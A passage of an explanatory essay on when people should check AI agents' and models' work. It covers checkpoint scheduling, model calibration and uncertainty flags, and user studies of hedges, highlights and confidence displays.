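*When Should Users Check?* describes a way to choose the best points to check an agent's work. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and editing a picture. People usually looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the mistake. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the later steps. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check.

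The model gives each part of this process a cost in seconds:

- confirming, which means deciding whether the work so far is right
- diagnosing, which means inspecting the steps since the last check, one by one, until the first mistake turns up
- correcting, which means telling the agent what to do differently
- redoing, which is the time the agent needs to repeat the work from the mistake onward

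Each step also has a probability of going right. Under the model's assumptions, an error makes every later step wrong, so once a person has confirmed a step, all the earlier ones are right too. A computer can then work backward from the end of the job, calculating the expected time for each possible next check and choosing the check with the shortest. Correction time doesn't affect the choice, because the person has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

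A 12-step job illustrates the trade-off. As in one of the paper's simulations, confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting takes 3 seconds per step and redoing takes 10 seconds per step. The example assumes that the agent makes at most one error and that the person confirms the repaired work. The table leaves out the agent's first run and the correction time, which are the same either way.

| Where the error is | One check at the end | Checks after steps 4, 8 and 12 |
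|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 136 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Step 12 | 66 seconds | 62 seconds |
| No error | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |

The extra checks save a minute when the error comes early, make little difference when it comes late, and waste 20 seconds when there is no error.

The best number of checks depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step job, the model's best schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right or fewer, but only one check at the end if the agent gets 99% right. The best schedule also puts more checks around riskier steps and spaces them farther apart when confirming takes longer.

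Long jobs can need checks in the middle even if the agent is very reliable. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an 85% chance of completing 16 steps without an error, but only a 37% chance of completing 100.

The researchers also simulated checks at random points, which did almost as well as the model's schedule when the number of checks was right. A company that doesn't know which steps are risky could therefore get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

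To test the model, the researchers had 48 participants supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited pictures and played a cooking game. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. As in the worked example, the benefit depended on where the error was. The extra checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased the time by 4.5% when the error came late.

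The 13.5% saving applies only to jobs with an error, because every task in the comparison contained one. At the success rates the researchers used, about a third of jobs would have no error, and the extra checks would only add time to those. Much of the saving also came from waiting less for the agent. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds per task confirming and diagnosing, while the agent worked for 196 seconds. Someone who does other work while the agent runs would gain less from a shorter wait and lose more from each interruption, a loss the model doesn't include.

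The schedule changed how often people checked and which steps they checked, but only because the system stopped and asked them to. The study measured how quickly people finished a correct job, not whether they caught more errors. The model assumes that people always recognize a mistake when they look for one, but in the earlier observations participants missed an error in 5 of 40 tasks. Two of these were hotel bookings where it wasn't clear whether choosing a slightly more expensive hotel in a better location was a mistake.

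A check on an agent's research would probably miss more errors. A screenshot can show that the agent picked the wrong travel date, but not that it copied the wrong year from a web page. To catch the wrong year, the person would have to check the source, which would take minutes instead of seconds. Under the model, the person should then make fewer checks, even though the error could affect everything the agent wrote afterward.

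The model also measures every error in lost time. Participants said they wanted more checks for important tasks, such as planning a trip, than for adding groceries to a cart. *When Should Users Check?* suggests that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The expected-loss rule supports this. At $20 an hour, a 10-second confirmation costs less than 6 cents. If the confirmation always catches the error, it is worth doing before any step with a 1% chance of costing the user more than about $5.60, and permanently deleting the wrong file could easily cost more than that.

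## When the model flags its own uncertainty

Forced pauses and quoted passages come with both right and wrong answers, so people still have to guess which answers to check. Self-flagging, in which a model marks all or part of its answer as uncertain, could narrow down which ones to check. How much it helps depends on how well the flags identify errors and how people treat unflagged answers.

### Where flags come from

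As a language model writes, it gives each possible next word a probability, so a program can mark the words in an answer that had a low probability. This takes almost no extra computation, but a low probability often means only that there were several good ways to continue. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* that a programming tool has many reasonable names to choose from for a new variable, so the one it picks can have a low probability without being a mistake.

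Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in words. Another method, which takes more computation, is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The two methods can conflict. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a medical exam question about a man with stomach pain, diarrhea and weight loss. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave different causes when the researchers repeated the question, and only one of those answers was right. Its wording was still confident, with phrases like "most likely", but its final answer was wrong.

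Repeated answers from one model, or answers from two separate systems, can also agree on a mistake if they all come from the same faulty web page. A model may then also assign a high probability to the words that contain the mistake.

Another approach is to train a separate program to estimate error from the model's internal signals. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 search the web and label 7,059 details from 150 AI responses as supported or unsupported. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the labels from signals such as word probabilities. Its estimates are easier to interpret than raw word probabilities, but any mistakes in the labels carry over to them.

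### Calibration in 2026

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right.

Some recent models are much more confident than accurate. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on answering questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the "clean" version of the test and mildly overconfident in the version with buried evidence.

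Suppose a company flagged every GPT-5.6-sol answer whose stated confidence was below 90%. In the buried-evidence version, it would flag five of the 123 answers, and four of those would be wrong. But 22 of the 118 unflagged answers would also be wrong, an error rate of 19%, barely less than the 21% for all the answers together.

Calibration also varies between models in ways that their general ability doesn't predict. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sorted answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 12 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 ranked second on the task but had a gap of 27 points. Most of the models were badly overconfident when their stated confidence was high, which is when a reader is least likely to check. GPT-5.2,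 however, had a gap of less than 1 point at its highest confidence level.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always stated 50% would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on how much reasoning it did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, scored 0.367. A company that uses a small model to save money may get less reliable uncertainty flags in addition to worse answers.

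Poorly calibrated confidence can still help people choose what to check, as long as higher confidence goes with fewer errors. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated as having at least a 50% chance of being solved. The model estimated its chance on each one, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. A randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model made these estimates before attempting the problems, so they don't measure confidence in finished answers, but a ranking this good would help someone with time for only a few checks.

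### Twenty checks in a hundred answers

Suppose a person gets 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and checking an answer always reveals whether it is right. The model flags 20 of the answers, 6 of which are wrong. The table shows how many errors the person catches on average.

| What the person checks | Checks | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 answers at random | 20 | 2 |
| The 20 flagged answers | 20 | 6 |
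| 70 answers at random | 70 | 7 |
| The 20 flagged answers and 50 others at random | 70 | 8.5 |

Someone who would have made 20 checks anyway catches three times as many errors by using the flag. Someone who used to check 70 answers and now checks only the flagged ones makes 50 fewer checks but misses one more error. At two minutes a check, this saves an hour and 40 minutes, which is worth the extra missed error for film trivia but not for drug doses.

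If the flag is no better than chance, only 2 of the 20 answers it marks are wrong. A person who would otherwise have checked 20 answers at random catches just as many errors, on average, by following it. But a person who cuts back from 70 checks to the 20 flagged answers catches 2 errors instead of 7. That person may not notice that the flag is useless, because most flagged answers turn out to be right even when the flag is good.

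Even a good flag adds less if it marks errors the reader would have noticed. If 4 of the 6 wrong answers looked odd, a careful reader would have checked those without the flag, so the flag exposes only 2 more.

### Accept, reject or pay for a better check

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when to act on a flag alone. They distinguish weak checks, which are fast, automatic scores, from strong checks, which are slow but reliable, such as inspection by a person. The user can accept each answer, reject it or request a strong check.

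If the score w is calibrated, it is the chance that the answer is right. Let L be the loss from accepting a wrong answer, V the loss from rejecting a right one, and c the loss from making a strong check. The average loss is then (1 − w)·L for accepting, w·V for rejecting and c for checking. If c is small enough for a strong check to be worthwhile, the smallest loss comes from rejecting when w is below c/V, accepting when it is above 1 − c/L, and checking in between. These are the same two thresholds as in Kuhle's model of readers, with a score for each answer in place of the author's reputation. Kiyani and colleagues use the same structure, with weights on the two kinds of error instead of L and V.

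Suppose a check costs $1, accepting a wrong answer loses $15 and rejecting a right one loses $5. The person should reject answers with less than a 20% chance of being right, accept those with more than about a 93% chance, and check the rest. In the 100-answer example, 70% of the 20 flagged answers and 95% of the other 80 are right, so the person should check the flagged answers and accept the others. The checks cost $20 and the four remaining errors cost $60, for a total of $80. Without the flag, every answer has a 90% chance of being right, and the best policy is to check all 100 for $100. The flag saves $20 but lets through four errors that checking every answer would have caught. Better information, like a more accurate system, can lead a sensible person to let more errors through.

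If the model is overconfident, the rule can lead a person to accept answers they should check. An answer with a stated confidence of 98% is above the 93% threshold, so the person accepts it. If such answers are right only 82% of the time, accepting one loses $2.70 on average, more than the $1 cost of checking it.

A confidence score has to be sharp as well as calibrated, meaning that it is often close to 0 or 1. A system that stated 90% confidence in all 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated if 90 were correct, but nobody could use its scores to choose which answers to check.

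Because real scores are often poorly calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that doesn't assume calibration. The user sets a limit on the share of wrong answers accepted and another on the share of right answers rejected, and the algorithm adjusts both thresholds as results from strong checks come in. If a strong check exposes a wrong answer with a score above the acceptance threshold, the algorithm raises that threshold. To find such answers, it has to run strong checks on a few randomly chosen answers that it would otherwise accept. In tests on mathematics and puzzles, the algorithm was about as reliable as running a strong check on every answer, but used far fewer strong checks.

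People who check only flagged answers skip that random step, so they can't learn how often the flag misses an error. In the 100-answer example, ten random checks among the 80 unflagged answers would have a 42% chance of finding at least one of the four errors there. That is a weak test in a single batch, but repeating it over several batches would be informative.

### Three levels of detail

According to the theory, a person who sees a flag makes the best use of a limited number of checks. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested what people do when flags mark the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or individual words.

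The participants were 192 Americans recruited through Prolific and divided equally into four groups. Nearly all had university degrees, and none had a medical job. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, they saw an answer written in advance by GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. People could open the links in the answer or use a Google search panel beside it.

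One group saw no flags. The whole-answer group saw a bar showing a single percentage from the model's output. The step-level group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The word-level group saw words shaded in red, with darker shades for less probable words.

The step-level flags reduced checking. The estimated chance that a person opened a link fell from 0.557 without flags to 0.318, and the chance of a web search fell from 0.342 to 0.247. The other two kinds of flag did not significantly change either. The table shows the other main results, with confidence on a scale of 1 to 5.

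| | No flags | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Chose the right answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Word-level flags made people agree with the AI more often, while the other two kinds of flag made them less confident in their own answers. About a third of the final answers were wrong, so that lower confidence was probably justified.

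Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people in the step-level group used the diagram as an internal check, so they saw less need for an outside source. One participant said they did not verify because the AI tool had summarized all the key information. This fits the prediction that people check less when an answer looks complete. The average time per question was about the same in every group, so people may have spent time reading the diagram that they would otherwise have spent on links.

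Making fewer checks did not lower the step-level group's accuracy, probably because checking helped so little on these questions. One participant described searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail because the word-level flags used word probabilities, the others used stated confidence, and each group saw a different display. Villavicencio and colleagues reasonably defend these differences as typical of real systems, but a plain diagram of the arguments without percentages might have reduced clicks just as much.

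### Did the flags direct checks to the wrong answers?

If flags work as intended, people should check wrong answers more than right ones, and by a wider margin than they would without flags. Villavicencio and colleagues report some differences in that direction. People in the whole-answer group were more likely to report searching the internet when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (40%). The step-level group opened more links and ran more searches when the AI was wrong. The group without flags showed no significant difference.

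The paper's own table makes this look less impressive. It gives these rates of logged checking:

| | Opened a link, AI right | Opened a link, AI wrong | Searched, AI right | Searched, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 39.3% | 85.1% | 26.5% | 33.2% |
| Whole answer | 47.5% | 66.7% | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| Steps | 20.2% | 36.6% | 14.8% | 31.6% |
| Words | 37.6% | 60.8% | 35.4% | 37.2% |

The group without flags has the largest gap in link clicks, although the text describes it as not significant. The 85.1% estimate is unreliable because its confidence interval extends to 103.3%, and a percentage of answers can't exceed 100%. For the step-level group, the text gives link-click rates of 11.8% and 20.4%, but the table gives 20.2% and 36.6%. The table's figures are more plausible because their average is close to the group's overall rate of 31.8%.

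Showing that groups differ requires an interaction test, which here checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers depends on the kind of flag. A significant difference in one group but not in another isn't enough. The only significant interaction in the paper is for link use, with none for agreement with the AI or for confidence. According to the analysis plan, these tests covered only the groups with flags, so even the significant one may not show that flags work better than no flags. In the whole-answer group, people reported using the links more often when the AI was right (65%) than when it was wrong (51%), the opposite of what a useful flag should achieve.

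The flags may have contained little information about which answers were wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues balanced the eight questions for both correctness and level of uncertainty. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to look uncertain, the flags were close to chance, and nobody could have used them to find the errors.

The paper also reports two different results for people's trust in the AI's answers. In the main analysis, trust did not differ significantly between groups, and the step-level group had the lowest score, at 3.44 out of 5. In a later exploratory analysis, that group had the highest score, at 3.52, and the group without flags had the lowest, at 3.24. The suggestion that the diagram raised confidence in the AI is based on the exploratory analysis, so it is too uncertain to explain the drop in checking. The drop appears in both the click logs and people's own reports.

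### Hedges, red numbers and highlighted code

Three earlier experiments used much older models, but they help separate the effect of a flag from how informative it is. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 404 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants answered eight medical questions with the help of responses that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Half of those responses were wrong. For some groups, half of the responses began with a hedge. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the response was wrong.

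People chose the right answer 63.9% of the time when the AI didn't hedge and 72.8% of the time when it used first-person hedges like "I'm not sure, but it seems". With impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", accuracy was 67.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. People with no AI did best, at 74.2%.

Because the hedges could not show which answers were wrong, they must have worked like a forced pause, by making people more cautious in general. In the group that saw first-person hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If only 10% of the AI's answers had been wrong, those changes would have lowered overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The hedges look better in a comparison of whole groups, where the people who saw them did no worse than the others on questions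 that the AI got right.

People in the first-person group also reported searching the internet more often when an answer was hedged, for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Kim and colleagues logged clicks on the links in the answers and found no increase. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a reason to avoid such hedges.

Small differences in how a model expresses confidence can greatly change how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". A model's phrasing can therefore affect reliance more than the difference in accuracy justifies.

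*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested flags that did contain information. In spring 2023, the researchers asked 120 people to compare pairs of SUVs by cargo space and length, using a search tool based on GPT-3. Some people saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red. Others saw those numbers in red and the more probable ones in green. The researchers set up the tool to be reliable on the first two comparisons and often wrong on its first answer to the third.

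On that third comparison, 26% of people without colors chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colors. Follow-up questions recorded in the logs explain the gap. Among people with colors who began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second task, where the tool was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third. Without colors, only 2 of 19 followed up on either task.

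This is the best evidence that a flag can lead people to check the answers that are wrong, though about half of those who saw the warning still didn't follow up. The conditions were also unusually favorable. People could check an answer by typing another question into the same box, and this usually worked because the researchers had given the tool the right measurements for every query except the first. A chatbot that gets the museum's opening year from a faulty page might repeat the wrong year when asked again.

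*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* compared two ways of highlighting code. Thirty programmers at a technology company each fixed three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex, with up to 10 minutes for each program. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on words with a low generation probability, and one had highlights on the parts that most people in an earlier group had changed.

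| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Programmers were significantly faster when highlights marked the parts of the code likely to need editing than when they marked words the model had given a low probability. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The low-probability highlights often fell on correct code and missed obvious errors. The edit highlights worked because people had already found the problems in those exact programs, and no company could arrange that for a new answer.

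Two groups in the later study by Villavicencio and colleagues were tested in similar ways. Shading individual words based on probabilities again failed to improve accuracy. So did showing a percentage for the whole answer, even though the questions came from the same medical collection that Kim and colleagues had used and half of the AI's answers were wrong, as in their study. Sentences that begin "I'm not sure" may affect people more than a number does, or people in 2026 may already be more suspicious of AI. Many participants in the group without flags said they verified answers because they knew that AI makes mistakes.

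### When a flag prompts a check and when it replaces one

When people believe a flag, the marked answers look riskier to them and the unmarked ones look safer. Which effect matters more depends on how often the person checked before. For someone who never checks, like many of the participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a flag can only add checks. In the 100-answer example, following the flag raises the number of errors that person catches from zero to six, but lowers it from ten to six for someone who always checks.

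A flag is more likely to prompt a check if it identifies what might be wrong. Mei and colleagues gave 18 people long AI answers and allowed them five checks per answer. One version labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other used the same scoring method but listed specific details in order of priority, with a possible mistake and a way to check each one. People used an average of 1.75 of the five checks on text without errors when they had the labels, compared with 0.13 when they had the list, which also cut their time from 29 minutes to 22.

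One participant said of the labels, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" Thirteen said the list drew their attention to facts they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. People who check only what seems odd miss errors in facts like these.

The list did not clearly improve people's verdicts on the details they checked. They were right 72.5% of the time with the list and 62.5% with labels, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. The experiment also required everyone to make exactly five checks, so it can't show whether the flags would have led people to check more or less. The diagram in the medical experiment was just as specific, and people there were free to stop checking. An explanation of what might be wrong can therefore help people plan a check or persuade them that somebody has already checked.

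### Reading the absence of a flag

A missing flag is evidence that an answer is correct, but not proof. In the 100-answer example, it lowers the chance of error from 10% to 5%. If the flag catches few of the errors, as with a 90% cutoff for GPT-5.6-sol, its absence barely lowers the chance of error.

People have reasons to assume that unmarked text has been checked. A system that marks some details seems to have examined them all, and the screen doesn't show which unmarked text passed a check and which was never checked. One participant in the *U-Lens* study said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another did the opposite and spent extra effort making sure the unmarked parts contained nothing important.

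The experiments give less support to this worry than the interviews do. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, the study of code, reports that programmers left 87.1% of unhighlighted code unchanged when other parts had highlights, compared with 79.3% of all code in programs without highlights. But the second figure includes the faulty parts, which programmers often changed even without highlights. A rough calculation from the reported averages, excluding those parts, gives about 87%, the same as with highlights. The highlights therefore made programmers change the marked code more, with no sign that they neglected the rest.

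Other results suggest the same thing. In the study by Kim and colleagues, when the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group chose the right answer more often (43.6%) than people who never saw a hedge (33.0%). Hedges on some answers may have made the first-person group suspicious of every answer. In the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people who saw high-confidence numbers in green did at least as well as those who saw only red, although few of the wrong numbers were green.

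None of these experiments lasted longer than one session. People might start out wary of unmarked text but relax after weeks of checking only marked text and never seeing an unmarked error. To test this, researchers could have one group use a system with flags for a month and another group use it without them. They could plant one error at the beginning and another at the end, both in sentences the system doesn't flag, and compare how often each group finds each error.

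### Flagging the stakes

All of these flags estimate p, the chance of error, but the value of a check also depends on L, the loss from a mistake. Suppose that in the 100-answer example a wrong answer costs $2, except for five unflagged answers where it would cost $200. A flagged answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of $0.60. Each of the five has a 5% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of $10. The person should check those five first, even though the system didn't flag them.

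In the two-threshold rule, a larger loss (L) raises the confidence needed to accept an answer without checking it. If a check costs $1, the threshold is about 93% for a $15 loss and 99.8% for a $500 loss. A system could therefore estimate its confidence the same way for every question, but flag a drug dose at 98% confidence and leave a film date unflagged at 60%.

It is probably easier to detect that an answer contains a dose, a legal deadline or a bank transfer than to detect that it is wrong, and doing so doesn't depend on the model's calibration. But the loss from a wrong answer also depends on the person. The same question about a dose may come from a parent with a sick child or from a novelist, so a system might have to ask what the answer is for. Sometimes the person already knows the stakes and lacks only an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong.

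A stakes flag on every medical answer would also soon resemble the unchanging line under each AI Overview. A few participants in the study by Kim and colleagues thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or to follow a rule against giving medical advice. Someone who reads a warning that way has little reason to check the particular answer. A message such as "confirm this dose on the package leaflet" would explain why to check and where. The medical experiments and the studies of SUVs and code didn't vary how serious a mistake would be, so they don't show whether people would follow that advice.
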